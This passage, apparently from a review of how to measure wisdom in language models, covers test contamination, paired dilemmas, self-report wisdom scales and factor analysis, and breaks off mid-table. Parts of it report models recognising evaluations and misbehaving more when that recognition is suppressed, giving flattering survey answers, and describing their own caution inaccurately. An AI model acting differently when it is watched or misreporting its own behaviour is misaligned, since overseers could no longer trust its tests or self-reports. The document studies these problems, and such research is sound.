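Most existing tests of metacognition in AI measure calibration: whether a model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. That works for questions with known answers, but nobody can mark a prediction about Dawn's headstone as correct. Johnson and colleagues would start from the tasks that measure wise reasoning in people. They would write new scenarios to avoid contamination, with enough detail to resemble real situations. CLASH offers some support for including this detail, since models performed significantly differently when Lee and colleagues simplified the dilemmas.

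Raters would judge the reasoning as well as the outcome. They could be people, or other models if their scores converge. Some scenarios would concern the AI system's own position, such as whether it should carry out an ethically debatable request. Because real situations will always differ from test scenarios, Johnson and colleagues regard such testing as only a start and want AI to enter the real world slowly. They report no results for any model.

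### Whether the text shows the strategy

Scoring the reasoning in a written answer is informative only if the answer shows which strategies produced it. Johnson and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in their own proposal. Training usually rewards a model's outputs rather than the reasoning behind them, so an output "may please a human judge for the wrong reasons". Such a system could imitate a wise person's decisions without being wise as they define it. They also cite evidence that models invent explanations that don't match how they reached an answer. Grossmann likewise distinguishes text that resembles wise reasoning from actual use of that reasoning.

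Johnson and colleagues discuss the theory that the human mind is "flat", meaning that people have no hidden reasons to look up and instead infer plausible ones after the fact. If so, the Michigan transcripts didn't record a reasoning process either. The scores could still be useful, because they correlated with relationships and mood, and those correlations don't depend on accurate introspection. The best evidence about a model would also have to come from outside the transcript.

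One way to test whether a model chooses its strategies to fit the situation is to change the facts and see whether the strategy changes. In another of their examples, a mother called Willa advises her quarrelling children to compromise over money, but would question that advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. The headstone letter could have a second version in which Dawn has already taken the full cost out of her parents' estate, so she would be paid twice if her brothers split the bill with her now. A model that chooses its strategies would stop recommending the split in this version. But a model that recommends it in both versions could still earn full marks for compromise each time, because the coding counts the search for a compromise and not whether the compromise is fair.

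Humility could be tested in the same way, with one version of the letter that omits the price of the stone and another that gives it. A good answer to the first might include the caveat that a lot depends on the price, which should disappear from the answer to the second. If a model hedges equally in both, the hedging is probably a habit of style. The score would be the difference between the two answers, so it wouldn't require the model to explain itself accurately. A model could pass by a process quite unlike human reasoning, but its users would still get advice that responds to their circumstances.

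Johnson and colleagues suggest a stricter training rule that rewards a model only when its strategy and its output are both right. The same rule would work for scoring. Qwen3-32B's "necessary evil" would then receive no credit, because the doubt had no effect on the answer.

Paired letters would also check the raters. A human and a model may agree closely because both like the same considerate phrases, in which case their scores don't measure wisdom. If raters give the proposal to split the bill equally high marks in both versions of the letter, they are not judging whether the strategy fits the case, even if they agree with each other.

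## A test-taker that has read the scoring manual

Changing the facts of a letter can show whether a model's advice depends on them. But a model may also have learned the published criteria and sample answers in training, an advantage the participants in Berlin and Michigan didn't have. Psychologists have studied a much milder version of this problem in people by telling them that the goal was to give a wise answer.

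### Telling people to be wise

Glück and Baltes (2006), in *Using the Concept of Wisdom to Enhance the Expression of Wisdom Knowledge*, tested whether the instruction "try to give a wise response" makes people's answers wiser. Their 318 participants came from three age groups. The researchers prompted some of them to think about wisdom, using prompts of three different strengths, and compared their answers with those of participants who received an instruction about intelligence or no such instruction.

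On average, the wisdom instructions made no difference. Participants with many of the resources associated with wisdom improved somewhat, while those with few did worse. The website Evidence-Based Wisdom lists intelligence, openness and rich life experience among these resources.

The hint helped only people who already had something to draw on, so the Berlin score must depend on more than knowing what the raters wanted. If it measured only that, the hint should have helped everyone, or at least hurt no one. Perhaps the people it didn't help tried to sound wise and gave lofty generalities instead of practical details. But the hint gave participants only the name of the goal, not the five criteria. With the full list, people might have gained by working through it point by point, whatever their resources. The experiment is therefore better evidence about models that have picked up the general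 idea of wisdom than about models that have learned the scoring manual.

Other instructions have raised scores without any appeal to wisdom. Staudinger and Joos (2000), in *Interactive Minds*, describe the experiment in which people consulted someone before answering. It involved 122 pairs of people who already knew each other, under five conditions:

- answering immediately, as in the standard procedure
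- thinking alone for ten minutes
- discussing the dilemma for ten minutes and then answering at once
- discussing it for ten minutes and then thinking alone for five
- spending ten minutes imagining what people whose advice they valued would say

People gained about one standard deviation both from discussion followed by time alone and from the imagined advice. Thinking alone helped significantly less, and discussion without time to reflect didn't help. The standard procedure evidently underestimates what people know.

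*In search of more tolerance* (Böhmig-Krumhaar et al., 2002) reports a study of 64 people, half in their twenties and half in their sixties. Some learned a guided thinking exercise adapted from the method of loci, a memory technique in which people attach ideas to places along an imagined route. Those who learned it then scored higher on value relativism than the untrained control group.

Both exercises come close to giving away a criterion. Someone who imagines what several other people would say is likely to mention values that differ from their own, which earns points for value relativism, and Böhmig-Krumhaar and colleagues designed their exercise to raise that score. This makes it hard to tell whether such an exercise helps people use what they know or just cues them on what to mention. A prompt that asks a model to imagine how the girl's grandmother and teacher would see her marriage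 has the same problem, so researchers should count such prompts as partial disclosure of the criteria.

### Four things a model may have absorbed

"Contamination" can refer to several kinds of material in the training data, and they undermine different conclusions.

| Material | How it could raise a score | Conclusion it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| The exact dilemmas | The model repeats points that other writers have made about them. | The model would do as well on a problem nobody has discussed. |
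| Sample answers | The model copies the content or structure of an answer that earned a high score. | The model can work out for itself what matters in a case. |
| The scoring criteria | The model mentions values, context and uncertainty in every answer. | The model mentions them because the case calls for it. |
| The general idea of wisdom | The model adopts a calm and balanced tone. | The tone reflects a stable trait of the model. |

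Sample answers in the training data compromise the test most, because a model can repeat one instead of working through the dilemma. They also tend to appear with the dilemma itself. Accounts of the Berlin research often print a low-scoring and a high-scoring reply next to the dilemma about the 15-year-old who wants to marry, so a model trained on that dilemma has probably also been trained on a good answer to it.

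Knowing roughly what wisdom is does the least damage to a test of knowledge. Every adult who takes the Berlin test has some idea of what wise advice sounds like, and so does any model trained on a large body of human writing. That knowledge matters more if the test is used to conclude that a model is wise by disposition, since the same model might sound quite different in another role.

To check for memorised answers, testers can give the model the opening sentence of a published high-scoring answer and ask it to continue. A word-for-word continuation proves that the model has memorised the text, but a model that fails to recite the answer may still have learned the points in it. Developers can also search their training data, which outside researchers usually can't do, but a search for exact wording would miss paraphrases and translations.

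These checks would not find the criteria in a form that anyone could remove, because advice columns, counselling textbooks and novels also recommend considering other people's values and admitting what one doesn't know. A model could therefore have learned most of what earns a high score under the manual without being trained on the manual itself.

### The facsimile problem

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar difficulty in a *Nature* article about testing moral competence. They use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates reasoning without understanding. The same doubt applies to a Berlin transcript.

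*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the argument to Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. When a person performs well, we usually attribute it to competence, but a model that performs well may only be reproducing patterns from texts in which people did the reasoning.

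Language models are most likely to retain what many texts repeat, and the best-known moral test questions are among the most repeated. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, today's models know both the questions and the commentary on them because they have "essentially memorized the entire internet." That exaggerates how much they memorize, since models can't recite most of what they trained on.

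Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, which use cases that a model is unlikely to have encountered and should answer wrongly if it is only matching patterns. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a trade-press report on their article, describes a case in which a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case resembles incest but has different ethical implications, so a model that rejects it solely as incest is probably reacting to the resemblance.

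This test is clever but has two weaknesses. Some people would probably react to the resemblance too, so a model's failure doesn't show that models differ from humans unless humans take the same test. The case has also appeared in *Nature* and in the press with an explanation of the right answer, so models trained since then may have learned it, and researchers will need another case.

Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the article, adds a test that should stay useful longer. Only some details of a situation matter ethically. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Researchers can generate many versions of one scenario by varying both kinds of detail, then check that the model's answer changes when the party is added but not when the weekday changes.

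The paired headstone letters tested only a relevant change, whether Dawn had already taken the money from the estate. Another version, in which she orders the stone in March instead of October, would show how much the advice varies when only an irrelevant detail changes. If changing the month alters the advice as often as learning that she has taken the money, the model isn't responding to the estate in particular.

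### What happens when researchers alter the items

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that most used pre-packaged scenarios that highlight what matters morally. Real problems seldom arrive in that form. Someone who asks for advice may include many irrelevant details and leave out an important one.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects the results by comparing six leading models of the time with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard ethical vignettes. But on new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than the ordinary people.

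This reversal is the most direct evidence here that scores on familiar items can overstate a skill. It doesn't prove that the models had memorised the standard vignettes, because the new scenarios were cluttered with irrelevant detail as well as unpublished. A fairer test of memory would compare published and new scenarios with the same amount of clutter. Stronger models have since replaced these, and may cope better with irrelevant detail.

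The Berlin dilemma about the girl who wants to marry has nine words, with no irrelevant detail and hardly any relevant considerations, so the respondent has to supply them. A good score on dilemmas like this therefore shows that a model can generate considerations, which is a different skill from finding the important ones in a long, rambling message. Advice-column letters test the second skill more, though editors have usually tidied them up.

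Changes of format can matter as much as changes of content. UAB Reporter quotes Haas and colleagues' article as finding that models gave substantially different answers, some of them directly opposite, when the same questions called for a brief open-ended response instead of a multiple-choice one. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg ran their relabelling experiment on the Moral Machine, a famous set of dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes fail. Models could have learned from plenty of commentary on the Moral Machine, yet changing the labels still reversed many of their preferences. Exposure to a test evidently doesn't guarantee stable or good answers.

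A drop in scores after rewording could therefore mean that the model had memorised the old wording, or only that its answers vary with any change of wording. Researchers can separate these explanations by rewording some new dilemmas as well. If scores fall by a full point on the published dilemmas but not at all on the new ones, memorisation is the likely explanation. If they fall by a point on both, the model is sensitive to wording in general.

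### Recognising a test

A model that has never seen a particular dilemma may still recognise that it comes from a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models which were evaluations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

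A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the answers. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some evidence that it can. The model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, and when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, it misbehaved more often in some of the tests. These were safety tests, and nobody knows whether the effect extends to advice about family conflicts.

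The Berlin dilemmas are probably easy to recognize as test questions. Few users would describe a crisis in nine words and then ask what "one" should consider and do. A real message might begin with the girl's name, continue with what her mother said last night and end in the middle of a thought. Researchers could give a model the same facts in both forms and compare the quality of its answers. If the answers to the test-like form score much higher, that score overstates how good the model's advice is in ordinary use.

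People also know when they are in a study, so recognition alone doesn't make a comparison unfair. But Berlin participants know only that the study is about how they think about problems. A model that recognises the format of a wisdom test may respond as if the prompt included Glück and Baltes's instruction, and their results suggest that this could raise or lower the score. Recognition could also lead a model to give the answer that looks best, a tendency that is easier to study with questionnaires.

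### Does knowing the criteria spoil the test?

The argument that this matters starts with the evidence for the scoring criteria. People whom others had nominated as wise scored well on them, and lay readers agreed with the ratings. But the people being tested didn't know what the raters were looking for. When they mentioned uncertainty, it was a sign of good judgement partly because nobody had told them to mention it. The evidence no longer applies when a respondent aims at such signs directly, just as an eye test doesn't measure the eyesight of someone who has memorised the chart.

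The opposing case is that the Berlin criteria, unlike the letters on an eye chart, have value of their own because they describe good advice. Anyone advising the 15-year-old should consider how she might feel at 25, and doing so is just as useful if the adviser learned it from a manual. We don't think less of doctors for studying the symptoms of a stroke before an examination. If wisdom-related knowledge is expertise, it must include knowing what to look for, and people have always learned some of that from books, proverbs and other people's advice.

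The second argument seems stronger for the criteria, but it depends on the model applying them to cases its training data didn't cover. The doctor's studying is useful because it helps with new patients. Memorised sample answers don't help with new cases, so the comparison with the eye chart holds for them, and also for criteria that a model applies mechanically. Knowing the symptoms of a stroke doesn't make someone a good doctor if they ask every patient about them, even one who came in with a splinter.

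Glück and Baltes's results fit this distinction. Everyone received the same instruction to be wise, but how much it helped depended on what they could do with it. For a model, the practical question is whether it can identify when a criterion applies.

### A crossed experiment

An experiment could separate these possibilities by independently varying whether the dilemma is published or new and whether the prompt discloses the five criteria. The experiment below is a proposal, and all its dilemmas, answers and scores are invented.

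Researchers would take ten published dilemmas and write ten new ones of similar length. Johnson and colleagues recommend new problems that keep the structure of the old ones and change the surface. Some of the new dilemmas should go further and have an unfamiliar structure too, or the model may just adapt an answer it has learned. For example:

> A 70-year-old widow discovers that her husband paid a stranger's rent for thirty years. The stranger has now written to ask whether the payments will continue.

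The researchers should keep the new dilemmas offline and retire them once they are published. The same model can answer with and without the criteria, because it starts each conversation afresh. People can't forget the criteria once they have seen them, so only half of the human comparison group would receive them.

The human answers also solve a problem of difficulty. New dilemmas may simply be harder than published ones, which would lower a model's score without any contamination. Participants who haven't come across either set give an estimate of that difference:

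contamination effect = (model's published score − model's new score) − (people's published score − people's new score)

If a model averages 5.7 on the published dilemmas and 4.2 on the new ones, and people average 3.6 and 3.4, the effect is the model's 1.5-point drop minus people's 0.2-point drop, or 1.3 points.

The number of dilemmas limits how precise this estimate can be, even with hundreds of answers to each one. Suppose the gap between the model's average and the human average varies from dilemma to dilemma with a standard deviation of 0.6. With ten dilemmas in each set, the standard error of the effect is 0.6 × √(1/10 + 1/10), about 0.27, so the 95% margin is a little over half a point. With three in each set, the standard error rises to 0.49. Because so few dilemmas also give a poor estimate of the spread, the margin would be about 1.4 points, which is larger than the effect.

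### Dilemmas where compromise is wrong

Even a model that scores high in all four conditions might only have learned to discuss other people's values, suggest a compromise and admit uncertainty, whatever the problem. This habit earns high scores on most published dilemmas. To detect it, test designers should pair each new dilemma with a clear-cut version, in which one or two changed facts make a balanced response wrong.

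- **The rent.** In the clear-cut version, the stranger threatens to send embarrassing photographs to the widow's children unless she keeps paying. This is blackmail, and an offer to pay half would be a bad compromise.
- **The wedding.** A man of 60 has been getting tired on the stairs and wants to put off seeing a doctor until after his daughter's wedding next month. In the clear-cut version it is the day of the wedding, he has crushing chest pain and a numb arm, and he wants to wait until the speeches are over. Nobody can be sure that it's a heart attack, but the uncertainty is a reason to call an ambulance now.

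A further item could imitate a published dilemma on the surface. It might begin with the familiar sentence about the 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, then add that the man is 34, her father owes him money and the wedding is on Saturday. Here is an invented reply:

> Families see marriage differently, and a marriage that troubles an outsider may mean honour and security to them. She may want something else by the time she is twenty. Since nobody can know how it will turn out, perhaps everyone could talk it over together and agree to wait a few months.

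The reply mentions values, the life course and uncertainty, and it includes a plan. A rater who credits each mention could give it respectable marks. A careful rater would object to its total relativism, which the manual rejects, but the rating rules also require raters to ignore the decision, which is the main problem here. The girl may be saying what her father told her to say, and a family meeting would put her in a room with the people who are pressuring her. Someone needs to speak to her alone and contact child protection services before Saturday.

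The clear-cut dilemmas therefore need a separate score. People with relevant experience would agree on what each one requires before any model answers. Each clear-cut dilemma would be paired with an open version, and a model would pass the pair only if it considered more than one course of action in the open version and firmly recommended the required action in the clear-cut one. A model that always compromises, or always recommends one action without considering others, would fail every pair.

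These invented results show what different explanations would predict. The last column is the share of pairs the model passes when the prompt does not disclose the criteria.

| Explanation | Published, undisclosed | Published, disclosed | New, undisclosed | New, disclosed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answers | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 35% |
| Criteria used only on request | 4.2 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 40% |
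| Criteria applied to everything | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 10% |
| Knowledge that fits the case | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 85% |
| Human comparison group | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 70% |

A model that remembers answers loses its advantage on new dilemmas. A model that uses the criteria only on request scores about a point and a half higher on both sets when the prompt discloses them. It has the relevant knowledge, but users benefit only if they happen to ask for the right things, so its score without disclosure is the better guide to its everyday advice.

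The four Berlin averages can't distinguish a model that applies the criteria to everything from one whose knowledge fits the case. This is a serious limitation of the published test, and telling the two apart requires the pairs. A researcher who ran only the crossed design and found high scores throughout might conclude that the model was wise, even though it would advise the widow to negotiate with a blackmailer.

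Real results would probably be harder to interpret, because a model might both remember some answers and follow the criteria when it sees them. It would then score low only on new dilemmas presented without the criteria. If a model already scores near the top of the scale, disclosing the criteria can't raise its score much, so a small gain isn't good evidence that it was already using them.

Researchers should also run the clear-cut dilemmas with the criteria disclosed. Suppose a model tells the man with chest pain to call an ambulance when it hasn't seen the criteria, but weighs his values against his daughter's when it has. The criteria would have made its advice worse, much as the instruction to be wise lowered the scores of some of Glück and Baltes's participants. A developer who trained a model to score highly on the Berlin criteria could cause the same harm on a much larger scale, and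 the model's Berlin score might still rise.

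## Answers to self-report wisdom questionnaires

Researchers could easily give a self-report scale to dozens of models, because it takes only a few minutes and some arithmetic, while scoring dilemmas and advice-column letters takes trained raters days of work. But the answers are hard to interpret, as they already were when people took these scales.

### The main scales

All 14 cognitive items on Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale are reverse-keyed to make it harder for respondents to flatter themselves. Jeffrey Webster's Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale has eight items for each of five dimensions, and nearly all are worded so that agreeing sounds wise.

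The San Diego Wisdom Scale began with 24 items on six components of wisdom, and its developers later added four items on a seventh component, spirituality. In *Abbreviated San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE-7) and Jeste-Thomas Wisdom Index (JTWI)*, Thomas, Palmer and colleagues (2022) used answers from 1,786 American adults to choose one item per component for a seven-item form.

| Scale | Dimensions | Sample item | Scoring |
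|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Dimensional (39 items) | Cognitive, reflective, affective | "I can be comfortable with all kinds of people" | Average of ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Self-Assessed (40 items) | Critical life experience, emotional regulation, reminiscence and reflectiveness, openness, humour | "I often think about my personal past" | Average of ratings from 1 to 6 |
| San Diego (28 items) | Self-reflection, pro-social behaviour, emotional regulation, acceptance of diverse perspectives, decisiveness, social advising, spirituality | "I enjoy learning things about other cultures" | Average of ratings from 1 to 5 |
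| San Diego, short form (7 items) | The same seven, with one item each | "I remain calm under pressure" | Average of ratings from 1 to 5 |

Before averaging, researchers flip the ratings of reverse-keyed items, so a 2 on a five-point scale becomes a 4.

The short form has a reliability of .74, against .84 for the long one. Their scores correlate at .92, partly because the long form includes the same seven items. With so few items, each one strongly affects the short form's score. A model that strongly disagrees with "My spiritual belief gives me inner strength", because it has no such belief, scores about 0.57 points lower than one that strongly agrees. On the social advising item, respondents lose points for saying that they often don't know what to tell people who want advice, though a Berlin rater might give credit for the same admission.

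Thomas and colleagues warn that scores on the three full scales are not interchangeable. They share less than 25% of their variance, which means they correlate below .50.

### Self-report and performance in people

The correlation of .25 between the Berlin score and Ardelt's scale in the Austrian sample was typical. Glück and colleagues also found correlations of .23 with Webster's scale and .30 with a third questionnaire, the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory. The Berlin score therefore shared only 5 to 9% of its variance with each questionnaire. The researchers also combined the 20 items that best captured what the three questionnaires had in common, but this set correlated with the Berlin score at only .21.

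The questionnaires don't always correlate strongly with one another either. Webster's and Ardelt's scales correlated at .26, about as weakly as each did with the Berlin measure, so the gap between self-report and performance is only part of the problem.

The Berlin score may not be the better measure. A separate group of coders rated the same people's life interviews for wisdom. Their ratings of the conflict interviews correlated at .26 with Ardelt's scale and .22 with the Berlin score. Their ratings of the painful-event interviews correlated at .26 with Webster's scale and .20 with the Berlin score.

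Austrians nominated as wise scored higher on average than other participants on both Webster's scale (4.62 against 4.27) and Ardelt's (3.82 against 3.60). Unlike the difference in Berlin scores, these differences hardly changed when the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary. They bear on Sternberg's old objection that a low self-rating could itself be a sign of wisdom. If modesty were strong enough, the wisest people would get the lowest scores, but the nominees' averages show no such reversal.

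So modesty doesn't reverse the scales' rankings, though it may lower some wise people's scores. The nominations are imperfect evidence too, because some nominators barely knew the person they named. Someone warm and self-assured might both impress acquaintances and give themselves high ratings. There is also some evidence of self-flattery. In an earlier study that Glück and colleagues cite, scores on Webster's scale correlated at .26 with a measure of positive self-deception. Ardelt's scale correlated at .24 with a measure of impression management, although Ardelt's own research had found no link with social desirability.

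### What a model's "agree" could mean

No published study appears to have given a language model a wisdom scale to answer. A 2024 essay by Rodriguez and Kannan, in *Exploring artificial intelligence as a tool for enhancing wisdom*, judges how well AI fits each of Webster's and Ardelt's dimensions, but no model answered any items. For instance, the essay credits AI with "experience" because AI can analyse vast datasets. The closest study is probably *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which gave models a 42-item questionnaire on psychological well-being, with items on personal growth and purpose in life. The rest of this section draws on questionnaires about personality, mood and chatbot habits, and their results may not fully apply to wisdom.

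Suppose a model agrees with "I remain calm under pressure". There are at least four things this could be.

| What "agree" could be | What we would then expect |
|---|---|
| A report of the model's behaviour | Models that agree more strongly give steadier answers when a user is furious or a task keeps failing. |
| A guess at the desirable answer | Agreement rises when the model can tell that it is taking a personality test, and falls when the alternative is equally flattering. |
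| A persona set by post-training | The same model agrees less, or less consistently, before post-training. |
| A typical human reply | The model agrees about as often as people do, and gives much the same rating for an average adult as for itself. |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Developers probably want their chatbots to sound calm because users like it, so the persona and the desirable answer may be the same. The persona may even be accurate, if the training that taught a model to call itself calm also made its answers steadier. Even a consistent self-description therefore needs to be checked against the model's behaviour.

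### Giving the desirable answer

The best-known early evidence comes from *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024), which gave models 100 items on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Some conversations presented a single item, and others presented up to 20 at once.

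When GPT-4 answered 20 items at once, its average neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, and its average scores on the other four personality traits rose. Its scores on the five traits shifted by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Increasing the number of items from one to ten shifted Llama 3's scores by 0.98 standard deviations and Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62, but those of the older Llama 2 by only 0.18.

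The models apparently recognized what kind of test they were taking. Given just five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. A model that answers 20 items together might also keep its answers consistent with one another, but that can't fully explain the shift, because telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey while showing it only one item had about the same effect as showing it five. A habit of agreeing can't fully explain the shift either, because rewording every item in the reverse direction reduced it only to 0.54 standard deviations in GPT-4.

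Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine later models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities and answered twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression significantly shifted scores on all five traits in all nine models.

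The researchers then paired the same statements so that both were about equally flattering, and asked the models which was more accurate. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired format recovered the invented personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because it produced 30 answers instead of 60. The models had been told to look good, so the experiment shows how easily they can distort a rating scale but doesn't measure how much they do so unprompted.

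A wisdom scale is probably at least as prone to socially desirable answers as a personality test, because nearly every item has an obviously admirable answer. But Salecha and colleagues suspect that the effect may be weaker for tests that are rarer in the training data, as wisdom scales are. Researchers could reduce the risk by giving each item in its own conversation. If they use paired statements and a model has to choose between staying calm and enjoying diverse viewpoints, its answer mostly shows which of two wise qualities it claims more strongly. It would be better to pair the calm item with something equally flattering that has little to do with wisdom, such as being punctual.

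### Persona or typical human reply

Comparing a model before and after post-training helps separate a trained persona from an imitation of the average person. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for six small open models. After post-training, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their trait scores varied less from run to run. The item "I remain calm under pressure" measures something close to low neuroticism, so post-training probably raises agreement with it too.

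Han and colleagues also compared self-descriptions with behaviour in 12 post-trained models, using tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model decided how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, when chance would give 50%. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to the user. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its links in the human direction, so the gap between self-description and behaviour may vary between models.

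The answer may also reflect something inside the model at that moment. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this in *Don't Ask*, using eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They built probes, which estimate a state such as happiness or focus from a model's internal activity, and tracked the probe scores through 100 conversations per model. At each turn, they used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model for a rating from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was "right now".

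The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from before the question. Even where the link was positive and significant, those scores explained 2% of the variation in ratings on average, compared with about 14% for probe scores taken just after the question. Asking the question moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking a neutral question about the length of the last reply. Over ten turns, self-rated happiness rose while the probe score for happiness fell.

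Pushing the model's internal activity towards a state usually changed the rating in the expected direction, so the ratings carried some information. But they were no more specific to that state than to the other three, and they changed little when the question was about the user's state instead of the model's. This pattern fits a general impression of the conversation better than a self-report, although a model and a user in a cheerful conversation might deserve similar ratings anyway. A momentary rating also can't establish that a model remains calm under pressure, because that is a lasting habit.

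### A questionnaire written for models

Perhaps these self-descriptions fail because the questionnaires describe differences between people, and models differ from one another in other ways. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 new items about habits known to vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses. The statements describe visible habits, don't mention feelings, and avoid words such as "always".

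Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras kept 100 of the statements, which formed five factors:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgement
- **Guardedness:** being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
- **Boldness:** being original, confident and opinionated
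- **Verbosity:** adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help

The internal consistency of each factor was at least .930, higher than most human questionnaires achieve.

To see how the models actually behaved, Contreras gave each one 20 everyday prompts five times, producing 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on the same five qualities. Three language models rated all 2,500, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

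| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The people and the judges agreed fairly well, so the models differed in ways observers could see. But the models' self-descriptions barely correlated with the human ratings (mean correlation .09, 95% interval −.07 to .18). Noise in the human ratings explains little of this, because their reliability of .31 to .62 would still allow correlations of .55 to .78.

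Guardedness is the most informative example because people rated it most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

Verbosity is the partial exception, with a correlation of .40 (95% interval −.18 to .70) that rises to .71 after correction for unreliability. The interval includes zero, so the correlation could be due to chance. Models that called themselves verbose didn't clearly write more words (.12), but they were somewhat more likely to end with offers of further help (.35).

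Contreras points out that people's self-ratings match other people's ratings best for traits that are easy to see and carry little praise or blame. Verbosity is one such trait. Guardedness is just as visible, but developers care a great deal about caution, and models may have learned to describe themselves in approved terms however they act. If this is right, models' self-ratings on wisdom scales are likely to be unreliable too, because developers want chatbots to claim calmness, compassion and open-mindedness.

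Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire format. The models ranked quite differently on the 60 situation items than on the statements about the same habits, with an average correlation of −.07. So a model's survey answers may not even predict what it says it would do in a particular case. The sample was also small, with 25 models, several from the same developer. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50. The study is good evidence against a strong overall link between self-report and behaviour, but it can't rule out a moderate one for a single trait.

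### When model judges agree with self-report

On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings and at .18 with people's. The difference is just significant (*p* = .04) in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons, so it needs replication. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so a shared preference for long or heavily formatted answers doesn't seem to explain the difference. The judges and the models answering the questionnaire may instead have learned a similar idea of a good assistant in post-training.

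To validate a wisdom scale for models cheaply, a researcher might have a model coder score each model's advice and check whether the scores match the questionnaire. A correlation of .53 would look like a success, and the researcher would have no reason to suspect a problem without asking people to rate the same advice.

A better check of the calm item would start with a statement about behaviour, such as "I tend to stick to the facts when a user is angry with me". Researchers could then put the same factual questions to about 50 models twice, once as a polite user and once as a furious user who insists on a wrong answer. Human raters would score how much worse each model's answers got under pressure. If the answers get no less worse for the models that agree most strongly with the statement than for the rest, agreement doesn't predict behaviour, even if each model gives the same response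 to the statement every time.

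## Whether questionnaire items hang together in models as they do in people

Researchers can check one statement about calmness against a model's behaviour, but Webster's scale has 40 statements and reports their average. Averaging makes sense only if the items have something in common. The usual evidence for this in people is that those who agree with one item tend to agree with the others on the same dimension. Models' answers might not follow that pattern. The evidence on models again comes mostly from other questionnaires, here about personality and risk-taking.

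### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many items by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. With a single trait, it treats each rating as a sum:

rating = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected rating from someone with an average level of the trait. The loading is how much the rating rises for each standard deviation increase in the trait, and the error covers everything else, such as misreading the item. For example, if "I remain calm under pressure" had an intercept of 3.5 and a loading of 0.6 on a five-point scale, people one standard deviation calmer than average would give it 4.1 on average.

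Researchers can't observe the trait directly, so they infer it from the correlations between items. With standardised ratings, two items that share only one trait should correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of .7 and .6 predict a correlation of .42. Researchers find the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations. They use exploratory analysis to find which items group together and confirmatory analysis to test a grouping chosen in advance. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least .95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be no higher than about .06.

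A factor summarises how items correlate without identifying the cause. If some respondents pick high numbers regardless of the item, that habit also makes items correlate and can look like a trait.

### When two groups' scores are comparable

Measurement invariance comes in levels, and each level permits more than the one before.

| Level | What must match in both groups | What researchers can then do |
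|---|---|---|
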